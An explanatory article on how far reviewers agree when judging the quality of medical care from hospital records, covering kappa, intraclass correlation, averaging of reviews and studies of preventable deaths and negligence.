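# How well reviewers agree when they judge the quality of decisions, with and without explicit criteria

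## Kinds of review and how agreement is measured

In retrospective review, experts look back at a decision and judge how sound it was. In medicine, a physician who took no part in a patient's care reads the hospital record, or case notes, and rates the care described there. In *Comparison of case note review methods for evaluating quality and safety*, Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2010) trace the first systematic attempts to Codman's work in 1912, and much of the present method to the Peer Review Organisations of 1970s North America. When several physicians read the same record independently, their ratings often differ, and researchers have spent decades measuring by how much. Developers of AI systems now also need to know how far graders agree, because they have people or other models grade answers against a rubric, a list of written criteria, and train on the grades.

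These reviewers try to judge decision quality, meaning how sound a choice was given what the decision-makers could know at the time, regardless of the outcome.

### One record, two verdicts

*A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) includes a physician's review of the notes of a man who died in an English hospital. He had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting obstruction of the airways, and was admitted when his symptoms worsened. Doctors gave him steroids, antibiotics and nebulised drugs on admission. Two days later the notes recorded that he was improving and that the team was considering early discharge, although his blood gases were no better and staff attributed his breathlessness to anxiety. He then went into severe respiratory failure, and staff did not decide whether to resuscitate him until he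 was very unwell. The physician scored the care 3 out of 6, meaning short of good practice, and commented that earlier referral to intensive care might have changed the outcome.

The study had one reviewer per record, but suppose a second physician reads the same notes and scores the care 5, meaning good. This physician gives weight to the correct drugs on admission, the respiratory team's visit and the good chest physiotherapy, and attributes the decline to the severity of the disease. Both physicians have read all the notes, but they disagree about how clear the warning signs were before the collapse and how much a late response should count against care that began well.

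Patients can do badly after good care and well after poor care, as Hutchinson and colleagues point out in their 2010 report, so a hospital that counted deaths to avoid such disputes could misjudge its care. In the 2013 scores, reviewers rated care below satisfactory for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived. By their judgment, taking each death as a sign of poor care would have been wrong about four times in five. These figures cannot prove that care made no difference to survival, because each record had only one score and errors in the scores would blur any real link.

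Death rates have other defects as a measure. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, call them a crude proxy because inevitable deaths are likely to obscure the preventable ones, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were. In children's emergency departments, according to *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, deaths may be too rare to give useful information about care. Doctors also have to choose before they know the result, so a lesson that depends on knowing it doesn't help the next doctor.

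### Three ways to review the record

In implicit review, an expert reads the record and gives an overall judgment by personal standards. For the COPD patient, the reviewer might write only "adequate" or "poor". The method works for any illness, needs no preparation for the particular case and is quick for experienced reviewers. Its weakness is that nobody else can inspect the standard the reviewer used.

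In structured implicit review, experts use a form that specifies what to look at and which questions to answer, but they still apply their own standards. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed an early version. One of its questions was whether the length of stay was appropriate given the patient's state at discharge, with four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Hutchinson and colleagues used a looser form in 2013. It divides the stay into admission, initial management and later management, and reviewers comment on and score each phase and the care overall, from 1 to 6. The COPD patient's care scored 4, 4 and 2 for the phases and 3 overall. The reviewer noted under later management that staff had switched the patient to inhalers too soon and that nurses had wrongly withheld his tablets.

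Each point on that scale has a written definition, but the definitions leave much to the reviewer's judgment, so two reviewers could follow the same form and give different scores. A score of 3 means that care fell short in one significant area without the potential to harm the patient. A score of 1 means that a significant shortfall did harm the patient or could have. The reviewer of the COPD record thought that earlier intensive care might have changed the outcome. Read literally, the definitions would make that a 1, but the reviewer gave a 3.

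In explicit review, also called criterion-based review, a reviewer checks a record against criteria written in advance. For COPD, Hutchinson and colleagues drew up 37 criteria from a national guideline and an existing national audit, and asked 17 senior physicians and specialist nurses which ones were essential. For example, the reviewer checks whether staff took a chest X-ray and the report is in the notes, and whether they prescribed antibiotics, nebulised bronchodilators and steroids. If the patient's blood pH fell below 7.35, the reviewer also checks whether the patient received help with breathing or, if not, whether the notes include a reason. The quality score is the percentage of criteria met.

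The COPD record does fairly well on this list at the start. The three drug treatments count as met, but the X-ray report counts as missing because, according to the structured review, nobody recorded the result. The pH question might cover part of what went wrong later. But the list has no item for a treatment plan that stayed the same while the patient got worse, or for tablets withheld by mistake, and those were among the faults that led the physician to mark the care down.

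Explicit review "does not seek judgements of care", according to the 2010 report. Whoever wrote the list of criteria already made those judgments when deciding what to include. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, a plan for comparing weekend and weekday care in hospitals, says that explicit review has higher agreement but can miss the finer points of care, and that the choice of criteria can introduce bias.

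### Kappa

The most obvious way to measure agreement is to calculate the percentage of cases on which two raters (the people judging the cases) give the same verdict. This percentage is easy to understand but not very informative on its own. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, raters checked the reports that medical experts write about people's ability to work. Two of the items had nearly equal raw agreement, at 82.5% and 80.6%, but their reliability coefficients were 0.89 and 0.29.

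A high percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two physicians review the same 100 hospital deaths and judge the preventability of each, meaning the chance that better care would have avoided it. Each calls 5 deaths preventable, but only 2 of those deaths are on both lists. The physicians agree on 94% of all the deaths, mostly because they both call 92 of them not preventable, but they agree on only 2 of the 8 that either physician called preventable.

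| | B: preventable | B: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: preventable** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A: not preventable** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 deaths, so raw agreement is 94%. Now imagine that each physician had handed out five "preventable" verdicts blindfold. Both would say "preventable" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would say "not preventable" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Blind verdicts would therefore agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

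kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means agreement is perfect.

If the six disagreements stay the same but the mix of deaths changes, so that both physicians agree on "preventable" for 47 deaths and "not preventable" for another 47, raw agreement is still 94%. Chance agreement drops to 50%, and kappa becomes 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88.

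*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reports the same effect in data from an eye study. Two examiners checked 60 eyes for a clinical sign and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Both said yes for 52 of those 53 eyes, and kappa was only 0.18. Rebalancing the agreed verdicts to 27 yes and 26 no, without changing the number of disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

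Kappa therefore depends on how common the fault is among the cases (its prevalence) and on how often each rater misses a real fault or sees one that is not there. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes how prevalence and these errors interact. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the truly preventable deaths and wrongly flag 5% of the others, and their mistakes are independent. If half the deaths are preventable, they agree on 79% of cases and kappa is 0.58. If 5% of the deaths are preventable, they agree on 89% of cases, but kappa is only 0.33. A study of unselected deaths and a study of suspicious ones can thus report very different kappas for equally good reviewers.

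Some statisticians regard this as a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports Gwet's objection that the overall shares of each verdict are the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement. The objection has force because a careful reviewer who says "not preventable" 95 times may have had good reason each time, yet the formula counts nearly all the resulting agreement as luck. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.93 for the table above.

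AC1 can also mislead. Suppose the two physicians each flag three deaths but never the same one. They still agree on the other 94, so AC1 is again about 0.94, while kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same split when all the agreement fell on a single verdict, with AC1 staying close to raw agreement and kappa going negative. Kappa is more informative here for someone who wants to find preventable deaths, because the reviewers have not confirmed even one. In the original table, too, a death that one physician flagged had only a 40% chance of being flagged by the other, and the kappa of 0.37 conveys that better than the 94% raw agreement does. It is sensible to print the full table, or at least the prevalence, next to whichever coefficient one prefers.

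### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores on a scale, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between cases. In the language of measurement it is signal divided by signal plus noise:

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from raters and noise)

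Single-review reliability is the ICC of one rating by one randomly chosen rater. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated it from 653 reviews by 22 trained physicians of 191 deaths of older patients with respiratory complaints in England and Wales. On a five-point scale of preventability, 27% of the variance lay between cases, so the single-review reliability was 0.27. Another 14% came from some reviewers being harsher than others overall. The remaining 58% was residual variance, which came from reviewers reacting differently to particular cases and from reviewers being inconsistent with themselves. No physician read the same record twice, so the study could not separate these two sources. Later work calls the three sources of disagreement level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. A finer scale from 0 to 100 did not improve reliability, which was also 0.27.

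"Signal" here means the average score a case would get if every reviewer in the pool read it, which is not necessarily the correct score.

The ICC depends on how much the cases vary, much as kappa depends on prevalence, because the variance between cases appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose reviewers score cases from 0 to 100, and their scores scatter around the average view of each case with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the cases themselves also differ with a standard deviation of 15, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 225) = 0.50. If the same reviewers score a more similar set of cases, with a standard deviation of 6, the ICC falls to 36 / (36 + 225) = 0.14, even though their scores scatter no more than before.

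Reliability can be low when the cases under review differ little. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, 13 physicians rated abstracts of patients' records for preventability, with four physicians rating each abstract. Of the 1,920 ratings, 80% were exactly 0 out of 100. The reliability of a single review was 0.14, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Together these figures imply a standard deviation of about 6 points between cases and about 15 points from noise. Much of the low reliability could be due to the physicians reading hundreds of deaths that nearly everyone thought unavoidable, rather than to poor judgment.

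Measured agreement also depends on how researchers prepare the scores. Hutchinson and colleagues converted each reviewer's scores into ranks before computing the ICC, because one reviewer's 7 out of 10 might be another's 8. Ranking largely keeps differences in harshness from counting as disagreement. That is reasonable if the aim is to sort cases from worse to better, but misleading if a fixed score triggers some consequence. In the British data on deaths, removing differences in harshness entirely would raise reliability only from 0.27 to about 0.32, so most of the disagreement there had another source.

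Kappa and the ICC can also give different results for the same records. For pairs of doctors in the 2010 report, the average ICC was 0.52 and the average kappa was 0.51. For pairs of nurses and other clinical staff, the figures were 0.46 and 0.22. The kappas were calculated from scores grouped into three categories and the ICCs from ranks on the ten-point scale, and the report attributes the gap to such differences in method. Comparing a kappa from one study with an ICC from another is therefore risky, even if faults were equally common in both studies.

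Researchers often describe these numbers with words such as "fair", "moderate" or "good", but the boundaries between the words are conventions with no mathematical basis. The 2010 report calls its ICCs of 0.46 to 0.52 "moderate" in the abstract and "fair" in the results chapter, and describes a value of 0.45 from an earlier study as "modest". In the worked example above, the kappas of 0.37 and 0.88 would get very different labels, although both came from two physicians who disagreed on six cases in a hundred.

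### Averaging several reviews

If one review is mostly noise, the natural remedy is to collect several and take the mean. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several independent ratings from that of one. Let r be the single-review reliability and k the number of reviews. Scale the total variance of one rating to 1, so that the signal is r and the noise is 1 − r. Averaging leaves the signal alone, since every reviewer is looking at the same case, and divides the noise by k. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to

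reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.27, ten reviews give 2.7 / 3.43 = 0.79 and eleven give 2.97 / 3.70 = 0.80. With r = 0.5, four reviews are enough, giving 2 / 2.5 = 0.80.

| Reviews averaged | Single-review reliability 0.27 | Single-review reliability 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

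Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use a target reliability of 0.8 for a decision about a single death. They round the reliability of a single review to 0.25 and calculate that 12 reviews are needed. This count is uncertain, because their 95% confidence interval for single-review reliability on the British five-point scale runs from 0.19, which would require 18 reviews, to 0.39, which would require 7. Few hospitals could spare even seven physicians for one set of notes. A hospital that wants only its own average score can get a usable figure from a few reviews of each of many deaths, because noise also cancels across cases.

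The Spearman-Brown formula can also be used to check published numbers. The study of hospital deaths reports a reliability of 0.14 for a single review and 0.68 for the mean of its four reviewers. Starting from 0.14, the formula gives 0.39 for four reviewers; to reach 0.68, the single-review figure would have to be about 0.35. Either one of the two published numbers is wrong or they were calculated differently, and until someone settles which, the 0.68 deserves little weight.

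The formula holds only if the reviewers make their errors independently. If two physicians discuss the case before scoring it, or if the second sees the first's score, their errors are correlated and the second review adds less than the formula predicts.

### Agreement is not correctness

Reviewers can agree because they share a mistake. Averaging their scores reduces the errors on which they differ, but not the ones they share. For example, everyone who reviews the COPD patient's notes knows that he died. If that knowledge leads each of eleven reviewers to score the late response one point too low, their average will also be one point too low, however reliable it is.

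Manaseki-Holland and colleagues cite evidence that physicians judge care more harshly after a bad outcome. When reviewers share a bias like this, it can make reliability look better. In the earlier example with an ICC of 0.50, cases and noise both had a standard deviation of 15 points, or a variance of 225. If half of the patients have bad outcomes for reasons unrelated to their care, and every reviewer takes 20 points off in those cases, the variance between cases rises by 100 to 325. The ICC then rises to 325 / 550, or 0.59, even though the judgments are worse.

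Explicit review can have the same problem for a different reason. Reviewers who find the same entry in the record will agree on whether a criterion was met, even if that criterion has no bearing on good care.

Low reliability limits how closely ratings can follow the truth. Checking whether reliable ratings are also correct requires an outside standard, and none exists for preventability, because nobody can observe whether a patient who died would have survived with better care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues find no evidence that physicians' estimates do more than roughly rank deaths by preventability, and they object to using the estimates to count preventable deaths. They would rather ask reviewers the simpler question of how good the care was.

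## Repeat reviews of hospital deaths

Most studies of hospital deaths have asked about preventability. To measure agreement, researchers give the same record to several trained physicians, who answer the same question about it without seeing each other's answers. If enough records have two or more reviews, and each reviewer reads many records, a statistical model can separate differences between deaths from differences between reviewers.

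Manaseki-Holland and colleagues analysed two sets of repeat reviews of hospital deaths, one American and one British. In both, physicians completed a structured implicit review form derived from RAND's. The American reviewers then judged whether better care would have prevented the death, while the British reviewers judged whether the death was preventable on the balance of probability, meaning a chance above 50%. Both groups chose one of five answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not", and then gave the same judgment as a number from 0 to 100.

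The trainers had the physician reviewers practise on sample records so that any remaining disagreements would be mostly matters of opinion, rather than the result of misreading the form or missing part of the notes. The American reviewers trained for one day, and the British reviewers for a day and a half, with practice at home between sessions.

### Deaths in American veterans' hospitals

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer first published the American reviews in 2001, in *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*. The patients had died in seven hospitals run by Veterans Affairs, the US government department that provides health care to military veterans. The researchers excluded 68 of the 179 records, almost all of them for patients who had advanced cancer or had come into hospital for comfort care. Thirteen physicians produced 383 reviews of the other 111. Deaths in which harm from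 care was likely were overrepresented, because the study the sample was drawn from was looking for patients whose laboratory results had worsened in hospital.

The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001). Leape's *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001) reports that Hayward and Hofer also estimated that, with optimal care, 6% of the patients would not have died, but only 0.5% would have been alive and "intact" three months later. The second figure is lower because many of the patients were close to death anyway and because Hayward and Hofer corrected for disagreement between reviewers.

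The two published reliability figures for these reviews differ. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, a systematic review of 23 studies, list an ICC of 0.34, while the 2016 analysis gives 0.23 for a single review. Both could be right if 0.34 describes an average of two reviews, since the Spearman-Brown formula raises 0.23 to 0.37 for two. The lower figure is the appropriate one for a single physician's verdict.

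### The British reviews and the variance table

The earlier reliability figure of 0.27 came from the British set, a group of 191 older respiratory patients. The table shows how Manaseki-Holland and colleagues divided the variance in both sets, with 95% confidence intervals for the first column.

| Reviews and scale | Between deaths (single-review reliability) | Between reviewers | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
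| UK, five-point | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.39) | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| UK, 0 to 100 | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.36) | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| US, five-point | 0.23 (0.10 to 0.36) | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| US, 0 to 100 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.33) | 0.07 | 0.71 |

The five-point answers accounted for 76% of the variation in the British percentages and 73% in the American ones, so the finer scale probably captured little opinion that five answers were too coarse to record. Differences in physicians' overall harshness made up a smaller share of the variance on the 0 to 100 scale, but the residual share was larger by a similar amount.

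The American rows come from the same 383 reviews that Hayward and Hofer used, so they don't independently confirm that paper's findings. The British rows come from new deaths and new reviewers, but the British team adapted the American form and modelled its training on the American sessions, and Hofer co-wrote both papers. The two sets of data therefore share one method, and the intervals are too wide to show whether British or American physicians agreed better.

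Low reliability had a large effect on the count of preventable deaths. British reviewers gave 635 ratings on the five-point scale, and 59 of these (9.3%) were "probably" or "definitely" preventable. In the American set, 33 of 383 ratings (8.6%) were in those two categories. Hayward and Hofer's published figure is lower, at 6%, perhaps because a record with fourteen reviews counts fourteen times in the raw tally. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used the variance estimates to predict how a typical reviewer would rate each death if reviewers were perfectly consistent. The share of deaths in the top two categories fell below 1% in both countries. On the 0 to 100 scale, the British median rose only from 10 to 11, but the range containing the middle half of the deaths narrowed from 3–28 to 7–18.

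### Why noise inflates a rare verdict

A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose reviewers' opinions of preventability follow a bell curve with a total variance of 1. If 9.3% of the opinions count as "preventable", the cut-off is 1.32 standard deviations above the mean. But only 27% of the variance comes from differences between deaths, so the average opinion of each death varies with a standard deviation of √0.27, or 0.52. The cut-off is 1.32 / 0.52 = 2.54 of these smaller standard deviations above the mean, and only about 0.6% of deaths lie beyond it. On this model, reviewers gave most of their "preventable" verdicts to deaths that the average reviewer would have placed below the cut-off.

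The errors don't cancel because far more deaths fall below the cut-off than above it. If a very large panel would call 10 of 1,000 deaths preventable, a single reviewer who catches 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags 4% of the other 990 will report about 48, nearly five times too many. If the panel would call 500 of the deaths preventable, a reviewer with the same error rates would report 420 (400 correctly and 20 wrongly), which is too few.

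Using several reviewers reduces the problem but does not remove it. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated studies in which three physicians review each death and the majority decides. When the average of the three reviews had a reliability of about 0.45, which implies about 0.21 for a single review, majority rule overestimated the rate of preventable deaths by 50 to 100% compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviews per death. In general, they expect substantial overestimates when the true rate is below 20%. Statistical corrections for measurement error can give much better estimates without so many reviews.

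The choice of model matters, though. The Canadian study of 480 deaths with four reviews each, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, used latent class analysis, which assumes that the deaths fall into hidden groups and infers the groups from the pattern of ratings. The model put 8.4% of the deaths in a "possibly preventable" group, although fewer than 3% of all ratings were above 50 out of 100. Here, counting high ratings would give a lower figure than the model, because each reviewer had only a 25% chance of rating a death in that group above 50. But the group is hard to interpret, because half of the ratings in it were 25 or lower and the confidence interval for that 25% chance runs from 0 to 32%.

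Manaseki-Holland and colleagues count deaths for which a typical reviewer would put the chance of prevention above one half. The Canadian researchers instead count deaths that are alike in raising some suspicion, and they say that only a fraction of these would truly have been preventable. This larger group may be more useful to a hospital choosing which records to review again, but it would be a mistake to report it as the number of deaths caused by poor care.

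A cut-off of 50% can also miscount preventable deaths, even if reviewers agree perfectly. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) gives the example of 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance of being prevented. Better care would have saved about 20 of these patients, but none of the deaths would be counted. If each death had a 60% chance of being prevented, all 100 would be counted, although better care would have saved only about 60 patients.

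The finding of "under 1%" therefore means that physicians of this kind would very rarely agree that a particular death was more likely than not preventable. It doesn't mean that better care would have saved fewer than 1% of the patients. The British reviewers' percentages averaged 17.5, which, taken literally, would be about 33 lives among 191 deaths, even though hardly any single death would pass the cut-off after the correction. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues would not accept the figure of 33, because they doubt that physicians' percentages are real probabilities.

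### English deaths reviewed twice

The largest English study found better agreement between reviewers. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewed 100 randomly chosen deaths at each of 34 hospital trusts, the National Health Service (NHS) organisations that run one or more hospitals. The first round covered deaths in 2009 at ten trusts, and the second covered deaths in 2012/13 at the other 24. NHS England's *Preventable Incidents, Survival and Mortality* (2021), the manual for the second round, lists Hayward's work on preventable deaths among the influences on the design, so this study is not fully independent of the American one either.

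Hogan and colleagues recruited 67 doctors with long experience as generalists, about a third of them recently retired, and assigned them to trusts they had no previous connection with. The doctors had a day of training, written guidance, a structured form and continuing support from the lead researcher. They first decided whether any problem in care had contributed to the death. If one had, they then judged whether the death was avoidable (used here to mean preventable) on a six-point scale. They discussed every death they considered at all avoidable with an expert reviewer, mainly to remove false positives.

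The reviewers judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) were more than 50% likely to have been avoidable. They called four of them definitely avoidable. A second doctor reviewed a random sample of 486 deaths from all 34 trusts, and kappa for whether a death was avoidable was 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.66). The first round alone had a kappa of 0.49 on 250 deaths. The two samples probably overlap, because the larger one included the ten trusts from the first round.

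Hogan and colleagues do not give the table behind the kappa, but it can be estimated. If each doctor judged 3.6% of the 486 deaths avoidable, each flagged about 17 or 18. A kappa of 0.45 then means that they agreed on about 8 of these deaths, and each flagged about 9 that the other did not. If one doctor judged a death avoidable, there was a slightly less than even chance that the other did too.

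This is much closer agreement than in the studies with an ICC of 0.27. On the bell-curve model, two reviewers with that ICC who each flag 3.6% of deaths would have a kappa of only about 0.07. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since Hogan and colleagues sampled from all adult medical and surgical deaths, not just those of older patients with respiratory complaints. The preliminary question about problems in care may also have raised agreement by removing most deaths from consideration. The discussions with experts are a more troubling explanation, because if both doctors consulted the same expert about a death, their verdicts were not independent and the kappa partly measures how consistent that expert was.

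Hogan and colleagues call their reliability moderate and say that high reliability would require five or more reviewers per record. This is consistent with their figure of 0.45, which the Spearman-Brown formula raises to 0.80 with five reviewers. A hospital whose reviewers agree only as well as those in the British respiratory study would need more than twice as many to reach 0.80.

The rate was less stable than its narrow confidence interval (3.0 to 4.3%) suggests, at 5.2% in the first round and 3.0% in the second. Over the same period, the share of deaths with even slight evidence of avoidability fell only from 11.3% to 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Care may have improved, but Hogan and colleagues offer other explanations: the second set of records described sicker patients, orders not to resuscitate had become more visible, the wording of the question had changed slightly,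 and doctors may have grown more reluctant to criticise colleagues. A small change in where reviewers draw the line at 50% can change the rate a lot even if care stays the same.

### The dispute over American death estimates

Disagreement between reviewers became part of a public argument about how many people die from medical error in the United States. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, estimated in its report *To Err Is Human* that these errors caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year. It based the range on two large reviews of hospital records, the Harvard Medical Practice Study in New York and a later study in Utah and Colorado.

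McDonald, Weiner and Hui soon objected in *Deaths due to medical errors are exaggerated in Institute of Medicine report* (2000), and a reply in the same journal denied that the deaths were exaggerated. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) re-examined the studies that the Institute had cited. Those studies supported its statement that care injures patients in 2.9 to 3.7% of hospital admissions, but they had not defined a preventable injury, and nobody had formally assessed how reliable the judgments of preventability were.

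When Hayward and Hofer published their results the following year, newspapers turned them into a new national total of deadly errors. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* cited a press report that put it at 5,000 to 15,000. Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study and helped write the Institute's report, says the press calculated this total from the paper's percentages. Hayward told Patient Safety Alert that he agreed with the Institute that quality problems were extensive. He also said that many supposed errors were really differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients.

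Leape replied that the veterans' study by Hayward and Hofer had confirmed the earlier high estimate, and he thought that should have been the headline. He wrote that their figure for probably preventable deaths, 6%, was "remarkably similar" to the 8% in the Harvard study, and that studies seldom agree so well.

The similarity of the two percentages is weak evidence that either is right. Both studies relied on one or a few physicians per record, and the later review by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues lists a kappa of only 0.24 for the Harvard judgments. Two studies with similar amounts of noise will produce similar numbers of false positives. With the error rates in the example of 1,000 deaths, a reviewer would report 4.8% of deaths as preventable if the true figure were 1% and 6.3% if it were 3%, so two studies would seem to agree well even if the true rates differed threefold.

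The 6% also comes from a selected group of deaths. Hayward and Hofer had removed more than a third of the deaths before review, and the remainder included extra cases with likely harm. If none of the removed deaths was preventable, the rate for the original sample is just under 4%. Other studies' results don't cluster around 6 to 8%. In a 1980s American study included in the 2019 review, three physicians reviewed each of 182 deaths. They judged 27% preventable by majority vote and 14% by unanimous vote. The hospitals had unusually high or low death rates, so these figures may not be typical, but the difference between them came from the voting rule alone.

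Leape's other objections are stronger. The sample was small and consisted of veterans in seven hospitals, which is a poor basis for any national total. Many records had only one review. Six percent of 111 deaths is about seven patients, as Leape points out, and 0.5% is about half a patient. He adds that more reviews of the same patients cannot make up for having so few of them.

He also suspected that physicians had become defensive after the Harvard figures appeared and wanted to show that things were not so bad. Hayward replied that his study had begun long before the Institute's report. That answers the concern about the publicity of 1999, but not about the Harvard results, which were published in 1991.

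Leape said that the 0.5% went against all other studies and common sense. Later evidence is more favorable to Hayward and Hofer. In the Canadian study, only 4 of the 480 deaths (0.8%) were possibly preventable by action in hospital and involved patients whom at least half of the reviewers expected to be alive three months later. Neither figure is an excuse for poor care. As Leape argued, errors are studied to protect the next patient, so an error is worth correcting even if the patient in the record had only days to live.

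### Ranking hospitals by preventable deaths

Random errors in individual reviews partly cancel out in a hospital's overall rate of preventable deaths, but such deaths are few and the rate differs little between hospitals. In 2015 the British government planned to rank English hospitals using reviews of 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos calculated that with about 160 hospitals and about 5% of deaths preventable, reviewers would find on average fewer than one preventable death per hospital a year.

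They then assumed, much more generously, that a computer program could select records so well that half of the deaths it chose were preventable, and that each hospital had 13 such records reviewed. Even if all the hospitals were equally good, seven or eight of the 160 would have 10 or more preventable deaths out of 13 in a typical year. By chance, the apparently worst hospitals would have 5.5 times as many preventable deaths as the apparently best.

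The English study had far more reviews per hospital but had the same problem. With 100 deaths reviewed per trust, chance alone would give most trusts between zero and seven avoidable deaths even if the true rate were 3.6% everywhere. Hogan and colleagues compared the trusts' rates of avoidable death with their standardised mortality ratios, which divide the number of deaths by the number expected for the hospital's mix of patients. A ratio 10 points higher was associated with an avoidable death rate only 0.3 percentage points higher, and the confidence interval included zero. They concluded that neither measure was suitable for comparing hospitals. In the second round, reviewers could have looked up a trust's mortality ratio before judging its records, which would have made the two measures seem more closely related than they were.

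The number of reviews needed to rank hospitals depends on how much hospitals really differ, which can't be estimated from the reliability of judgments on single deaths. In 2019, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found no published estimate of that variation for preventable deaths, so they made one by reanalysing data from 22 hospitals. On that basis, ranking could take 200 to 300 reviews per hospital. For 160 hospitals, that would be 32,000 to 48,000 reviews, at least sixteen times as many as the government had planned.

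If each hospital's own staff review its deaths, a hospital with lenient reviewers will appear safer than one with harsh reviewers. More reviews by the same people would only make this false difference look more certain. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues therefore recommend distributing records and reviewers more or less at random across the health system, with standard selection and training.

The NHS in England has since made reviews of hospital deaths mandatory, partly so that each trust can publish its number of preventable deaths and partly so that staff can learn from mistakes. In one English study included in the 2019 review, clinicians at four trusts in the north-east reviewed 7,370 deaths, but the study reported no agreement figure of its own. It instead cited the figure of 0.45 from Hogan and colleagues, whose reviewers came from outside the trusts and had expert support.

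More recent work suggests that reviewers still disagree when they are asked about quality of care instead of preventability. Te's doctoral thesis, *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement* (2021), describes moderate to high disagreement when several clinicians judge the overall quality of care in the same notes. Te used data from a study of specialist-led acute care to test whether the reviewers' attitudes, their backgrounds or the patients' characteristics explained the disagreement. The reviewers' attitudes had no significant influence on their judgments, and much of the variation remained unexplained.

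## Repeat reviews for adverse events and negligence

In the two American studies behind the Institute of Medicine's estimate, physicians judged whether medical care had injured the patient and, if it had, whether the care was negligent. They were not asked about preventability. In both studies, other physicians later reviewed some of the same records, so agreement on the two questions can be compared.

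### Nurses screen, physicians judge

The earlier of the two, the Harvard Medical Practice Study, covered patients who left New York hospitals in 1984. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, describe a two-stage review. Trained nurses and records analysts first screened about 30,000 records for explicit triggers. Studdert, Brennan and Thomas (2000), in *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, mention 19 triggers, including unplanned readmissions and unexpected events during the stay. About a quarter of the records had at least one trigger, and two physicians independently read each of these. Supervisors rescreened 1% of the records and found that the first screeners had flagged 89% of those they should have.

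The physicians' stage was a structured implicit review in which they looked for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the disease. They counted only injuries that lengthened the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. They rated their confidence that an adverse event had occurred from 1 ("little or no evidence") to 6 ("virtually certain evidence"). If they saw more than minimal evidence of one, they also rated their confidence that it was due to negligence, meaning care below the standard expected of physicians in that community. Either verdict required an average score of at least 4 ("more likely than not"). When the two physicians disagreed about whether there was an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the record independently.

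A bad reaction to a drug is an adverse event whether or not anyone was negligent. Prescribing the drug was negligent if the patient had a known sensitivity to it, but not if the drug was appropriate and the patient was taking it for the first time. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of the state's hospital patients had an adverse event and that 1.0% had one caused by negligence.

### Less agreement about negligence than about injury

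To test reliability, a second team repeated the physicians' stage for 318 records at two hospitals.

| Judgment | Both reviews yes | Only one yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

Raw agreement was higher for negligence than for adverse events only because both reviews rarely found negligence. Of the 69 records in which at least one review found an adverse event, both found one in 35, or about half. Of the 25 records in which at least one review found negligence, both found it in 4.

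Even the four cases that both reviews called negligent may reflect agreement about injury more than agreement about negligence, since a review could report negligence only where it had found an injury. One review called 27% of its adverse events negligent and the other 29%. If both had assigned those verdicts at random among the injuries they found, they would have agreed that about 3 of the 35 injuries they both found were negligent.

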